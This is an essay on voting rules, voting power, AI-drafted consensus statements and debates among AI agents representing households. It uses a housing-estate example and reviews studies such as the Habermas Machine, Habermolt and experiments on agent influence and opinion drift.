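Plan B wins under the Borda count, a points rule, with 110 points to 105 for A and 85 for C. B does well because only the 25 shopkeepers rank it last, while 35 households rank A last and 40 rank C last.

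The estate could instead hold a series of head-to-head votes. If it puts A against B and then the winner against C, plan C wins.

The Schulze method, which Markus Schulze devised in the 1990s, uses all the head-to-head results. It compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. C beats A directly, with 60 households. But A beats B with 65 households and B beats C with 75, so A has a chain to C with a strength of 65 and ranks above it. A also ranks above B, because its direct win has a strength of 65, while B's only chain to A runs through C and has a strength of 60. Plan A therefore wins. When three plans form a cycle, the method in effect ignores the smallest majority, which here is the 60 households that prefer C to A.

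None of these rules meets Arrow's condition of independence, but they differ on other conditions that people might reasonably want:

| Rule | Winner on the estate | Always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one | Near copies of a plan neither help nor harm it | Never elects a plan that everyone likes less than another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borda | B | No | No | Yes |
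| A against B, then the winner against C | C | Yes | No | No |

The Borda count can reject an option that most people rank first. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example with seven voters. Four rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. Candidate a has a majority of first choices, but b wins by 9 points to 8. People who like compromise may think this is the right result, since nobody ranks b last.

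Near copies matter more when agents draft the plans. Suppose a tenant's agent proposes plan D, which is plan A without its trees, and every household ranks it just below A. Under the Borda count, which now gives three points for a first place, A rises to 205 points while B and C tie on 145, so the tenants' favourite wins because somebody added a worse version of it. A series of head-to-head votes can instead select D, even though all 100 households prefer A to it. If the estate votes on A against C, then the winner against B, then the winner against D, the winners are C, B and finally D. Under the Schulze method, A wins with or without D.

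This is a good reason for the estate to choose the Schulze method if its agents may add new plans. But with four or more options, a household can occasionally get a worse result under Schulze by voting than by staying away, which never happens under the Borda count. The Schulze method is also harder to explain to an owner who wants to know why 60 households' preference for C over A didn't count. For a fixed list of plans that nobody can add to, the Borda count is easier to defend than this example suggests. Head-to-head votes in sequence are hard to defend unless the estate draws the order by lot.

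The estate also has to decide how large a majority a change requires. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), language models voting under majority rule enacted a change in 15 of 24 cases of conflict. Under unanimity they did so in 2 of 24, and both changes benefited everyone. Unanimity protects people from decisions that harm them, but the models also missed deals that would have helped everyone. In 26 of 60 games under unanimity, such a deal passed only when the researchers showed the models numerical counts and a reminder of the threshold, and in one game it passed only without the counts. A failed vote among agents is therefore weak evidence that no deal would have helped everyone.

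### Power and weight

If each group sends one agent instead of one per household, the agents could cast 40, 35 and 25 votes, but an agent's share of the votes can be very different from its power to affect the result. The usual measure of that power is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in 1965 to attack weighted voting in local government. A group is critical to a combination of groups that has enough votes to win if the combination would lose without it. A group's Banzhaf index is the number of winning combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all the groups.

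| Groups voting yes | Votes | Critical groups under a simple majority | Critical groups under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants and owners | 75 | Both | Both |
| Tenants and shopkeepers | 65 | Both | None, because they lose |
| Owners and shopkeepers | 60 | Both | None, because they lose |
| All three | 100 | None | Tenants and owners |

Under a simple majority, each group casts two of the six critical votes, so all three have an index of one third. The tenants' 15 extra votes over the shopkeepers give them no extra power, because any two groups can outvote the third. Under a two-thirds rule, which requires 67 votes, the tenants and owners each have an index of one half. The shopkeepers have an index of zero, because their agent's 25 votes can never change the result.

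This is easy to miss, because people often adopt a two-thirds rule to protect minorities. Small changes in the number of votes each group holds can also greatly change its power. If two of the owners' households became shops, the tenants and shopkeepers would have exactly 67 votes between them. The shopkeepers' index would rise from zero to one fifth, the same as the owners', and the tenants' would rise to three fifths. Nassau County, New York, had a similar problem in 1964, when the members of its county board had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and needed 58 to win. Any two of the three largest could win together, and no combination without two of them could, so the member with 21 votes had no more power than the members with 2.

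The British scientist Lionel Penrose had worked on the same problem in 1946, but from the point of view of the people behind the representatives. Suppose every household in a group of n votes yes or no by tossing a coin, and the group's agent casts all its votes with the majority. The chance that one household decides how its agent votes is then about

√(2/πn)

This is roughly 13% for a tenant and 16% for a shopkeeper. It falls as the group grows, but more slowly than the group's size rises. Every household therefore has the same influence on the final result only if each group's power is proportional to the square root of its membership. On the estate, the tenants would have about 37% of the power, the owners 34% and the shopkeepers 29%.

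Penrose's rule applies to voting power, which may stay the same when the votes change. If the estate gave its agents 37, 34 and 29 votes, the three groups would still have equal power under a simple majority, and the shopkeepers would still have none under a two-thirds rule. With only three groups, equal power is the closest any set of votes can get to Penrose's shares. Under equal power, a shopkeeper's household has about a quarter more influence than a tenant's.

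The weak point of Penrose's square root rule is its assumption that people vote as if tossing coins, independently and with equal chances of going either way. Neighbours with the same landlord or the same trade tend to agree, and on the estate they agree completely. If that is typical, the square root understates how many people lose when the tenants' agent loses, and votes in proportion to membership are fairer. The Banzhaf index has a similar limitation, because it treats every combination of groups as equally likely, regardless of what the groups want. It is best for checking whether a rule leaves anyone with no power.

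The estate can avoid most of this by letting each group's agent split its votes to match its households' preferences. If 30 tenants want a plan and 10 don't, their agent casts 30 votes for it and 10 against. Each agent can still argue and bargain as its group's single representative, but households that disagree with their group's majority still have their votes counted.

### When a machine writes the options

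So far the estate has chosen from three plans that somebody else drew. Voting theory traditionally deals only with options already on the ballot, but language models can also write new ones. *Generative Social Choice* gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which let voters choose between staying in the European Union and leaving it, but offered none of the arrangements in between that might have had more support.

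The method in *Generative Social Choice* needs a language model to answer two kinds of query. In a predicting query, the model estimates how much a particular person would like a particular statement. In a generating query, the model is given a set of people and a number r, and writes the statement that makes the r-th most satisfied person in the set as satisfied as possible. If r is the size of the set, the model has to write something that even the least satisfied person can accept. If r is 1, it can write exactly what one person wants and ignore the others.

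Balanced justified representation is a standard for judging whether a slate of k statements represents n people fairly. It requires assigning each person to a statement so that every statement has an equal share of the people, n/k. The slate fails if some group of at least n/k people would all rate the same statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level. With 100 households and a slate of four, 25 households are enough to be entitled to a statement, so the shopkeepers can't be left out. With a slate of three, they would need 34. Whoever chooses the length of the slate may therefore decide whether the shopkeepers are represented.

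The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because a slate passes as long as one member of the group has a statement at the level in question, even if the other 24 shopkeepers don't.

To build a slate of four, the system looks for the statement that 25 households would like most, adds it to the slate, removes the 25 households that like it best, and repeats this with the rest. On the estate, the first three statements might represent 25 tenants, 25 owners and the 25 shopkeepers. The fourth would have to represent the remaining 15 tenants and 10 owners, who agree about little except that B is better than C.

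If the model answers both kinds of query perfectly, the finished slate meets the standard when compared with every statement anyone could write. But a model can read only so much text at once, which is a problem for large groups. For a slate of four, the guarantee is impossible if the model can consider no more than 18 of the 100 households together. In theory, if people's opinions follow patterns, as they usually do, a random sample is enough, and it doesn't need to grow with the population.

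Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They collected long written answers from 100 Americans, who also rated statements on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o's predictions of those ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points. The model was good at writing a statement for people who had much in common but bad at identifying them, so the researchers used a separate clustering method for that. The final slate had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one expressing discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

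A new sample of 100 people then rated the five statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement in the way that produced the highest ratings. Of the 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A much simpler method did nearly as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked it once for five statements, 78 people gave the resulting slate one of the top two ratings. Most of the success seems to come from having five statements to choose from and a favourable matching. The more complicated method mainly adds the guarantee, which depends on the accuracy of the model's answers.

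A 2025 sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, works out what happens when those answers are wrong. If the model's statements attract only 80% as much support as the best possible ones, a group has to be 1.25 times as large to be guaranteed representation. A quarter of the slate would then require 32 households, so the 25 shopkeepers would lose their guarantee. The sequel also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the nine get 90% of the text, so readers can tell roughly how common a view is from the length of its passage.

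The new system beat four simpler methods on all the datasets, which came from reviews of medicines and from 41 residents' ideas for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. In Bowling Green, residents' predicted satisfaction averaged 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for the best alternative. But GPT-4o both wrote the statements and, with a different prompt, scored them. The residents never said whether they felt represented.

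A slate like this is useful when a council wants to know what people think. It can include statements that contradict each other, as the abortion slate did, and it doesn't require a compromise. But the estate can build only one street, so it eventually needs a single text.

### One statement for everyone

The best-known attempt to write a group statement is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. It worked with small groups of British participants on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several possible group statements from the participants' written opinions. A second model, trained on how participants had ranked earlier statements, predicted how each member would rank the new ones. The system used the Schulze method to combine the predicted rankings and returned the winning statement. After a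 round of criticism, it produced a revised statement in the same way.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after the round of criticism gave minorities more than their proportional weight, possibly because people who disliked the first draft had more to say about it. The number of rounds therefore affects how much weight each side's opinions get.

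In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), several members of the team assess what the system would need before anyone used it for real decisions. They attribute most of its success to the simulated election rather than to the quality of the drafting. The results therefore depend heavily on the predicted rankings, which may be less accurate for some people than for others. For example, models can misread people who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. The system also had no way to ensure that its drafts covered the range of opinion in the group. If no draft mentions the loading bay, the final statement won't mention it either, even if the rankings are predicted perfectly and counted fairly.

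They are also cautious about larger groups. A statement that has to please thousands of people may end up short and bland, and nobody can easily check whether it reflects 1,000 opinions or includes some the model invented. One proposal is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find a statement for each table, and then combine these in stages. People could at least check their own table's statement. But the result can then depend on who sits together. If the estate's 25 shopkeepers were spread evenly over ten tables, they would have two or three seats at each and might not shape any table's statement. If they sat together, they would write at least two of the ten statements. Any system that combines opinions in stages should therefore publish how it forms the groups.

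Newer systems are designed to protect the participant whom a statement suits least. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply social choice methods while the model is writing, instead of choosing among finished drafts. Their search method produced statements that suited the least-satisfied participant better than the Habermas Machine's did.

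### Vague statements and large parties

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could read the result and object to it. On Habermolt, agents write and rank the group statements while their users are away, and the Schulze method picks a winner. When a new statement arrives, the platform places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent next visits. This keeps the rankings complete, but the count temporarily includes opinions that no agent or user has formed.

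Low and colleagues compared this system with nine other ways of producing a statement, using ten discussions from the platform. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' users and scored how specific it was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The table shows three of the ten methods. Representation is the share of comparisons that a method's statements won against those from a single ordinary prompt, and each cell gives one figure from each judge.

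| Method | Representation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own system | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |
| Another way of counting the same rankings | 57% and 88% | 2.3 and 1.6 |
| One model, with a prompt to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |

The statements that represented people best were vague, and the most specific ones came from a model that was simply told to be specific. Low and colleagues see this as a trade-off. A statement that names who must do what by when will lose some of the people who liked the general idea. On the estate, nearly everyone could support "a safe and lively street", but a builder couldn't act on it, and the households would still have to choose between A, B and C.

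The size of the trade-off is less certain. Two language models rated how well the statements represented people by predicting what users would think. One rated the specific statements far worse than Habermolt's, and the other rated them almost as good. If the second was closer to the truth, agents could seek much more specific agreements while representing people almost as well. Changing the counting rule also made surprisingly little difference. That doesn't contradict the estate example, because rules mostly give different results when there is a cycle or a close contest, and the ten discussions may have had neither.

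Formal votes instead give a drafting model an incentive to satisfy whoever has enough votes. *PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 2,225 debates in the European Parliament. A model reads the positions and seat counts of two, four or six parties and drafts a resolution meant to pass. Another model estimates what share of each party would vote for it. Its estimates for real resolutions had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual votes.

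The two strongest models in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, passed 87% to 93% of resolutions by simple majority but only 52% to 63% when passage required two-thirds. Copying the largest party's position would have passed 73% to 80% by simple majority, so a good part of the models' success required no skill at compromise. Successful drafts usually relied on the largest party's support, and the models seldom managed to unite smaller parties instead. Even when the models were told to do as well as possible for the least satisfied party, that party's predicted support averaged only about 3.5 out of 9 with six parties.

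Zhang and colleagues interpret the models' reliance on large parties as a weakness, but some of that reliance follows from the arithmetic of voting. A party with half the seats will support most resolutions that pass, whoever writes them. On the estate, a draft that needs 67 votes must satisfy the tenants and the owners, but it can pass without conceding anything to the shopkeepers. A model that ignored the shopkeepers would be doing what the voting rule rewards. To show that a model favours large groups, a test would have to identify cases where smaller groups could have won together and measure how often the model found their compromise.

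When the researchers assigned seats to parties at random, the parties still did about as well relative to each other as they had in the real Parliament. Information about European politics in the models' training data seems to have influenced their drafts. An estate could guard against this by removing the groups' names before it asks for a draft. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may write better compromises, but the threshold would still determine whose support those compromises need.

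### Whether losers can accept a text they can't inspect

Suppose an estate adopts a compromise street plan written by a language model, and an owner who dislikes it asks why it has no parking on the north side. If the estate had chosen the plan by Borda count, the owner could add up the points and see exactly how the decision was reached. The owner can't check the model's process this way, and the explanation it generates may not match how it produced the plan.

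Revel and Pénigaud think this rules out binding decisions by such systems. They argue that political authority depends on informed consent, and that people can't give informed consent to rules they don't understand. Voting is crude, but everyone can see that each person has one vote, and everyone knows that everyone else can see it. Nobody can check whether a language model gave all 100 opinions the same attention. Losers also need somebody who can answer for the result, and a model has no stable commitments they could hold it to. Revel and Pénigaud would use machine-written statements to help a group understand itself, and leave the decision to people. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, also want language models kept out of formal decisions where people have deep disagreements and unequal power, though they think the models could help people find information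 and hold leaders to account.

The usual reply is that the machine only makes suggestions. Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, approve or reject. If the households vote on the compromise, its authority comes from their votes, so it doesn't matter much how the model arrived at it. People already accept this with human drafters. Few voters know how a committee settled on the wording of a bill, and many of the committee's reasons never appear in the minutes.

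This reply answers the complaint that a machine has made the decision, but it is less convincing against the complaint that the machine has limited the choice. A yes-or-no vote compares the draft with whatever exists now, and when majority preferences form a cycle, some draft can always win that vote. On the estate, a majority would replace plan A with C, C with B, and B with A. Approval therefore shows only that most households prefer the draft to the current street. The draft may still be an unfair compromise, and they might have preferred something the model didn't offer.

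*Generative Social Choice* has a better version of the reply, under the motto "trust, but verify". Participants vote on each other's statements as well as on the machine's slate, and the group adopts the slate only if no participant's statement shows that it has ignored a large enough group. The estate could do something similar for a single plan. The model would write several drafts, any household could add its own, and the households would rank them all themselves. A published rule would then determine the winner from the rankings. The model's reasoning would remain hidden, but it would no longer decide the result. The owner who wanted parking on the north side could put that on the ballot and see how many neighbours agreed.

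This arrangement answers most of Revel and Pénigaud's objection, because the count is open and equal. It also makes the choice of rule more important, because a rule that rewards near copies would let a model affect the result by writing five versions of one plan. But people have to read the drafts, and agents are attractive largely because people don't have time to read. For 100 households deciding about one street, the reading takes an evening. A city that put hundreds of questions a year to its residents' agents could ask residents to read the drafts for only a few of them. The other decisions would rest on texts that most of the people bound by them had never seen.

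## Debate among agents in place of debate among people

People who are too busy to read the drafts are also too busy to take part in the debates behind them. On the estate, agents could debate the loading bay and the level crossings overnight and produce a recommendation. But deliberative democrats think a vote gets much of its authority from the debate before it, and they had in mind a debate among people.

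### What deliberative democrats ask of a debate

The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave an influential account of deliberative democracy in 1989. In his ideal, participants are free, because nothing outside the discussion settles the answer in advance. They give reasons for and against each proposal, and only those reasons count. They are equals, so wealth and rank give nobody's contribution extra weight. They look for a conclusion that everyone finds convincing, and they vote if they can't find one. Peter, in *Deliberative Democracy*, quotes Cohen describing the core idea as "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens".

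The political theorist Bernard Manin argued in 1987 that legitimacy comes from the process by which people form their will, rather than from the will they start with. In his account, people begin with incomplete and partly conflicting wishes, and they learn what they want by hearing from others. If Manin is right, an agent that accurately reports its household's earlier ranking may be reporting a will that the household hasn't finished forming.

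Jürgen Habermas proposed rules for an ideal discussion. Anyone able to speak may join, introduce or question any claim, and express attitudes, wishes and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, add that participants should give reasons that free and equal people seeking fair terms of cooperation can accept.

These accounts differ in detail, but all require inclusion, equal standing, reasons that others can accept, and openness to changing one's mind. Agents whose principals are absent can meet some of these requirements better than others.

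Inclusion is the easiest part of public debate for agents to reproduce, because a hundred agents can attend a meeting that clashes with bedtime or a late shift. But an agent can express only the needs it has information about. A shopkeeper who hears someone propose a raised kerb may realise at once that the delivery trolley won't get over it, but the shopkeeper's agent won't raise the problem unless the trolley came up in the shopkeeper's interview.

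Agents have one real advantage in giving participants equal standing. In human groups, men and people of high status tend to talk more. Agents that exchange text under aliases don't reveal anyone's accent, age or job, and the organisers can allow each agent one message per round. But inequalities outside the discussion remain. In *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen argues that people need some basis for confidence that reasoning will decide the matter, and that gross inequalities of power undermine it. For example, firms that can cheaply move their investment elsewhere are unlikely to accept the discipline of a reasoned debate about labour standards. Similarly, if the owner of the estate's largest shop threatens to close it, the threat is just as powerful when an agent delivers it.

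Language models can give reasons for almost anything, but the people who are supposed to find those reasons acceptable aren't there. If the tenants' agent accepts an argument for plan C, this doesn't show that any tenant would. The reasons may also be rationalisations, though this is a familiar problem with human politicians. Gutmann and Thompson describe how, in the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, each side suspected that the other's reasons were cover for partisan politics. They still find it remarkable that the government kept trying to justify its decision and opponents kept answering with reasoned criticism.

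Openness to persuasion is the hardest demand for an agent to meet. A person persuaded by a good argument votes for what they now believe, but an agent that changes its position and votes accordingly is voting for something its principal doesn't believe. If the agent never changes its position, the debate is only an exchange of prepared statements. It can consult its principal before voting, but that uses up some of the time it was meant to save.

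### What wins a debate among agents

The DeepMind study by Anthis and colleagues began with 1,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people drafted rules for AI swarms, which are groups of AI agents that work together. The agents agreed too easily, and every discussion ended at the earliest round the system allowed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of other groups' policies. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required humans to approve certain actions.

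The researchers therefore switched to a task in which one side's gain is another's loss. Five agents had to divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were asking people's consent, limiting government surveillance, using as little data as possible, and paying people for their data. The measure of an agent's influence was how close the group's final budget came to the one its principal wanted:

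similarity = 100 − ½(|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the percentages the principal wanted for the four priorities, and g₁ to g₄ are the percentages the group chose. If a principal wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each, the similarity is 80.

Across 5,947 of these discussions, the researchers randomly varied six things about each agent. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, to be less cooperative, or to state their principal's preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than giving the true ones. Agents that spoke later in a round also had more influence. Among the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly from one another. Whether an agent relied on personal stories and emotion or on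 structured logic made no detectable difference.

A second experiment of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, found the same pattern. It gives a sense of how large the effects are, if those of length and cooperativeness are steady across their whole range:

| Difference between two agents | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | about 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | about 3.1 points |
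| Preferences stated in numbers | about 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | about 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | about 1.3 points |

These effects look small, but the effect of being represented at all was also small. The final budget was on average 75.0% similar to what a principal wanted when that principal had an agent in the discussion, and 68.8% similar when the budget came from a different group, a difference of 6.2 percentage points. If the effects of wordiness and stubbornness add together, an agent with both traits would gain about as much over one that is brief and obliging.

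This result is awkward for anyone who hopes the better argument will win, because a message's length and its place in the speaking order are not reasons to agree with it. Good arguments may still have had an effect, since the researchers varied the style of the arguments and not their quality. Later speakers may have gained because the neutral agent redrafted the budget just after they spoke. An estate could limit every agent to the same number of words and draw the speaking order by lot. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, such as ten turns that each agent can use at any point, but nobody has tested whether these measures would make influence more equal.

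Stubbornness is harder to deal with because some principals have good reason to hold firm. The six tenants who need level crossings shouldn't have to be as flexible as a neighbour who mildly prefers trees.

### What 746 people thought of it

The study's 746 participants, all Americans, each tried three ways of deciding the budget, in random order: joining the discussion, sending an agent, and leaving the decision to a single AI. In what the researchers call "direct discussion," one person talked with four AI agents that played invented people.

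Participants didn't debate other people in any of the three processes, so their satisfaction ratings of 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10 can't be used to compare agents with a discussion among humans. When the researchers asked people to make that comparison, opinion split evenly, but they would have had to imagine the human discussion.

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. Calculated from the ratings out of 10, the figure is only a little over half. Ratings of procedural justice, which covers whether the process was fair and ethical, did not differ significantly between joining the discussion and sending an agent. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, so any real difference is probably small. But these ratings measure only perceived legitimacy, and a participant could rate a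 discussion as fair even if the wordiest agent had won.

Participants generally agreed that their agent represented their opinions accurately, and this reported accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between sending an agent and taking part themselves. Predicting people's opinions better may therefore do little to close the gap. Some comments suggest other causes. One person felt they had "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the others had "steamrolled" their agent. People whose agents were less cooperative were more inclined to prefer agents over speaking for themselves. This creates a conflict between what each person wants from an agent and what is fair to the group, because a stubborn agent pleases its owner and moves the budget toward its own position.

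The study's participants also divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their answers changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them, so being represented doesn't seem to stop people from reconsidering. However, some of this change would probably have occurred if people had just answered twice. Participants also gave ratings and comments during the process, so they were paying much closer attention than a household that sends an agent because it is busy.

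### Agents that change sides without hearing an argument

Agents that are open to persuasion should change their minds when they hear a good argument and not otherwise. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested this by taking the other agents' arguments away. The researchers used six models to play invented Koreans and put the agents in groups of six, with three on each side of a policy question, such as whether to fight pollution with stricter penalties or voluntary efforts. After three rounds of debate, between 35% and 50% of the agents had changed sides, depending on the model. The researchers then repeated the exercise but let each agent see only its own earlier messages. For five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as when the agents could read each other's arguments.

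A group's starting position made little difference either. On six of the seven questions, groups that began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other, or evenly divided all finished close together, on the side that most agents had chosen in a private survey before any debate. The most likely explanation is that the agents were drifting towards the model's default view. Taubenfeld and colleagues found the same drift in simulated partisans in 2024.

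A council that read the transcripts would probably not notice if the debate had changed no agent's mind. Two other models scored the debates on how well the agents justified their views, how respectful they were and how much they responded to each other. Groups in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well as groups in which 47% did. Agents that reason alone can also write as if they were considering what others have said.

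In South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll, 59.3% of participants supported finishing the two reactors before their three-day session and 59.2% did after it. In the test, support among agents built from participants' survey records moved by up to 18 points during their debates, and with all six models a majority ended up in favour of halting construction. If those agents had decided, they would have reversed the recommendation of the people they represented. The agents knew only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, so agents that had interviewed the people they represented might have done better. When the agents were also told which side each person had taken in the first survey, the final result came closer to the real one, mostly because the agents adopted that side.

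When the researchers restated an agent's starting position in a single line, far fewer agents changed sides, so a designer could reduce drift simply by reminding each agent of its principal's view before every turn. But an agent with that reminder also hardly responds to argument. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* deliberately accepts this trade-off. Each of its lawmaker agents keeps to its lawmaker's recorded vote throughout, and only the joint statement changes from round to round.

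Agents also respond to the source of an argument in a way that people in a good discussion shouldn't. In the Korean study, each agent read an argument against its own position, with or without a label giving its source. Fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. When it was attributed to the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% switched. A shopkeeper's agent that behaved this way would give the least weight to arguments from the neighbours it was sent to listen to.

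### Following the majority

In other experiments, agents followed their peers too readily. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave difficult multiple-choice questions to groups of five agents running on GPT-4o and studied the questions on which the agents disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, 37% of the agents changed their answer. Of those that kept their answer, 29% switched to another agent's answer after seeing the others' answers without their reasons. Of these switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

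The researchers also made up the other four agents' answers to test how much the number of correct peers mattered. The agents were right 14% of the time when one of the four peers had the correct answer, 61% when two did, and 89% when three did. Following the majority is often sensible in an exam, because several people who agree on a fact are more likely to be right. But on the estate, 75 households preferring B to C is no evidence that a shopkeeper should prefer B. The organisers can reduce the risk of agents following the majority by hiding the running count from them until they vote.

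The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one dealt with facts and counted how many peers held an answer, while the other dealt with policy and presented a single argument. The models also differ a lot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when asked to reconsider alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. An estate would have to test the model it plans to use, including how often it changes its answers without input from others.

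Discussion didn't improve the agents' group decision in Hao and colleagues' main experiment. On the questions that divided the agents, reading each other's full reasoning raised their individual accuracy to 46%, compared with 42% when they reconsidered alone. But the majority vote across all the questions was right 77.35% of the time either way, and the discussions used 57% more text. The agents all ran on one model and had only one round of discussion, so a more varied group might gain more.

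A position that an agent adopts during a debate may not last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents played a Democrat, a Republican and a neutral participant. When they had to give a closing statement, they tended to return to their earlier views. Some of the neutral agents running on Google's Gemma took sides, and a few were more extreme than the partisans. *When Roles Fail* (2026) distinguishes failing to keep an assigned role from having a biased opinion. A system that relies on structured disagreement needs its agents to keep their assigned roles, whatever their views on the topic.

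This is good reason not to assume that a principal has changed their mind just because their agent has changed its position. The agent can record the argument that led to the change and ask the household whether it agrees with that argument. If the agent can't name one, it should go back to following its instructions.

Debates among agents may be more useful for finding arguments than for settling them. The number of distinct reasons given by the agents in the Korean study nearly doubled over three rounds, and most agents gave reasons for both sides. The estate could run such a debate before its meeting and give every household a one-page list of the points raised. Someone would still need to check the list with residents, because the researchers could not tell whether the agents' arguments were the ones people care about.

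### Lazar and Manuali's objections

Even agents that never drifted would not satisfy Lazar and Manuali. They judge uses of language models by six democratic values, three of which matter for their own sake. Equality means that everyone has the same standing in the procedure that ultimately controls political power. Authorisation means that those who exercise power get it from the people and answer to them. Participation is valuable because political activity is part of a good life.

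The other three are valuable for their effects. Conciliation lets people with opposed interests live together, because losers who have watched a clear and fair procedure have a reason to accept its result. Through transformation, people's political preferences change as they come into contact with each other, and may move closer together. Through collective intelligence, many people make better decisions by pooling what they know.

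Lazar and Manuali concede that well-made agents could follow their principals' preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. Their objections are about what would be missing even if it succeeded.

One objection to having agents debate in place of people is that people would lose the benefits of participation, including the civic virtues they develop by taking part in politics. Lafont's *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?* gives a related reason for concern. Under the ideal of self-rule, laws must benefit the people they govern, and those people must also decide what benefits them. An agent that wins shopkeepers a good loading bay without involving them in that decision meets only the first requirement.

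Lazar and Manuali also object that people represented by agents get no chance to reconsider their preferences. The systems they reviewed asked people for their opinions once and extrapolated from the answers. Lazar and Manuali accept that several rounds of questions could fix this.

They consider it a more fundamental loss that citizens who send agents don't meet their opponents. Seeing a question from an opponent's point of view, and changing one's mind through that meeting, is valuable in itself as well as for the decision it leads to. They suspect that much of this depends on being in the same room, where people are more willing to make concessions.

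Finally, Lazar and Manuali doubt that agents would preserve collective intelligence. Agents may be less varied than the people they represent, and if so, it is also unclear whether the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about when majorities tend to be right, applies to them. Low and colleagues found very similar opinions on Habermolt, which supports this worry. Lazar and Manuali add that political conflict reveals hidden information, and that people active in public life sometimes propose something new instead of compromising between existing views. For example, a shopkeeper who has spent years arguing about deliveries might suggest a shared depot that no interviewer would have asked about.

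### Replies on behalf of the agents

The objection about frozen preferences is the easiest to answer. When the tenants' agent explains why six households need level crossings, the shopkeeper's agent can forward the explanation to the shopkeeper and ask whether it changes their ranking. This takes a few minutes and can happen after every round. The message should contain the tenants' own words, since the agent's summary might introduce the model's bias.

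Reports like this could also provide some of what people gain from meeting their opponents. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI interviewer talked to people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work, including the minimum wage and the hiring of foreign workers. Other participants could then see where everyone probably stood on a proposal. They had to open three profiles from different parts of the range of views, each with voice recordings of the person describing their experience.

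In a randomised experiment, 181 people saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the profiles considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and felt they understood the others better. They also saw the others as more rational and more worthy of respect. This is encouraging because the people who lose a decision are the hardest to persuade to accept it.

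Participants in the experiment, however, heard real people's voices, and an agent's account of what another agent said might not have the same effect. The recordings also didn't consistently make people more curious about the others or more willing to engage with them, and sometimes made the divisions more obvious. Like the fairness ratings in the DeepMind study, these results concern perceived legitimacy.

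A broader reply is that almost everyone is already absent from deliberation. Citizens' assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Everyone else learns the result from the news or never hears of it. Parliaments deliberate on behalf of millions, and Gutmann and Thompson's demand for reasons applies to "citizens and their representatives". A resident of a large city who sends an agent therefore isn't giving up a place in the debate that they would otherwise have had.

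This reply works well for a city but badly for the estate, whose 100 households would fit in a school hall. Sending agents there would replace a meeting that could take place. Even in a city, an assembly has an advantage over a debate among agents, because some citizens have met, listened and changed their minds, and the others can ask them why. Lazar and Manuali's point about meeting opponents is therefore a reason to keep some human deliberation, but not to forbid agents everywhere.

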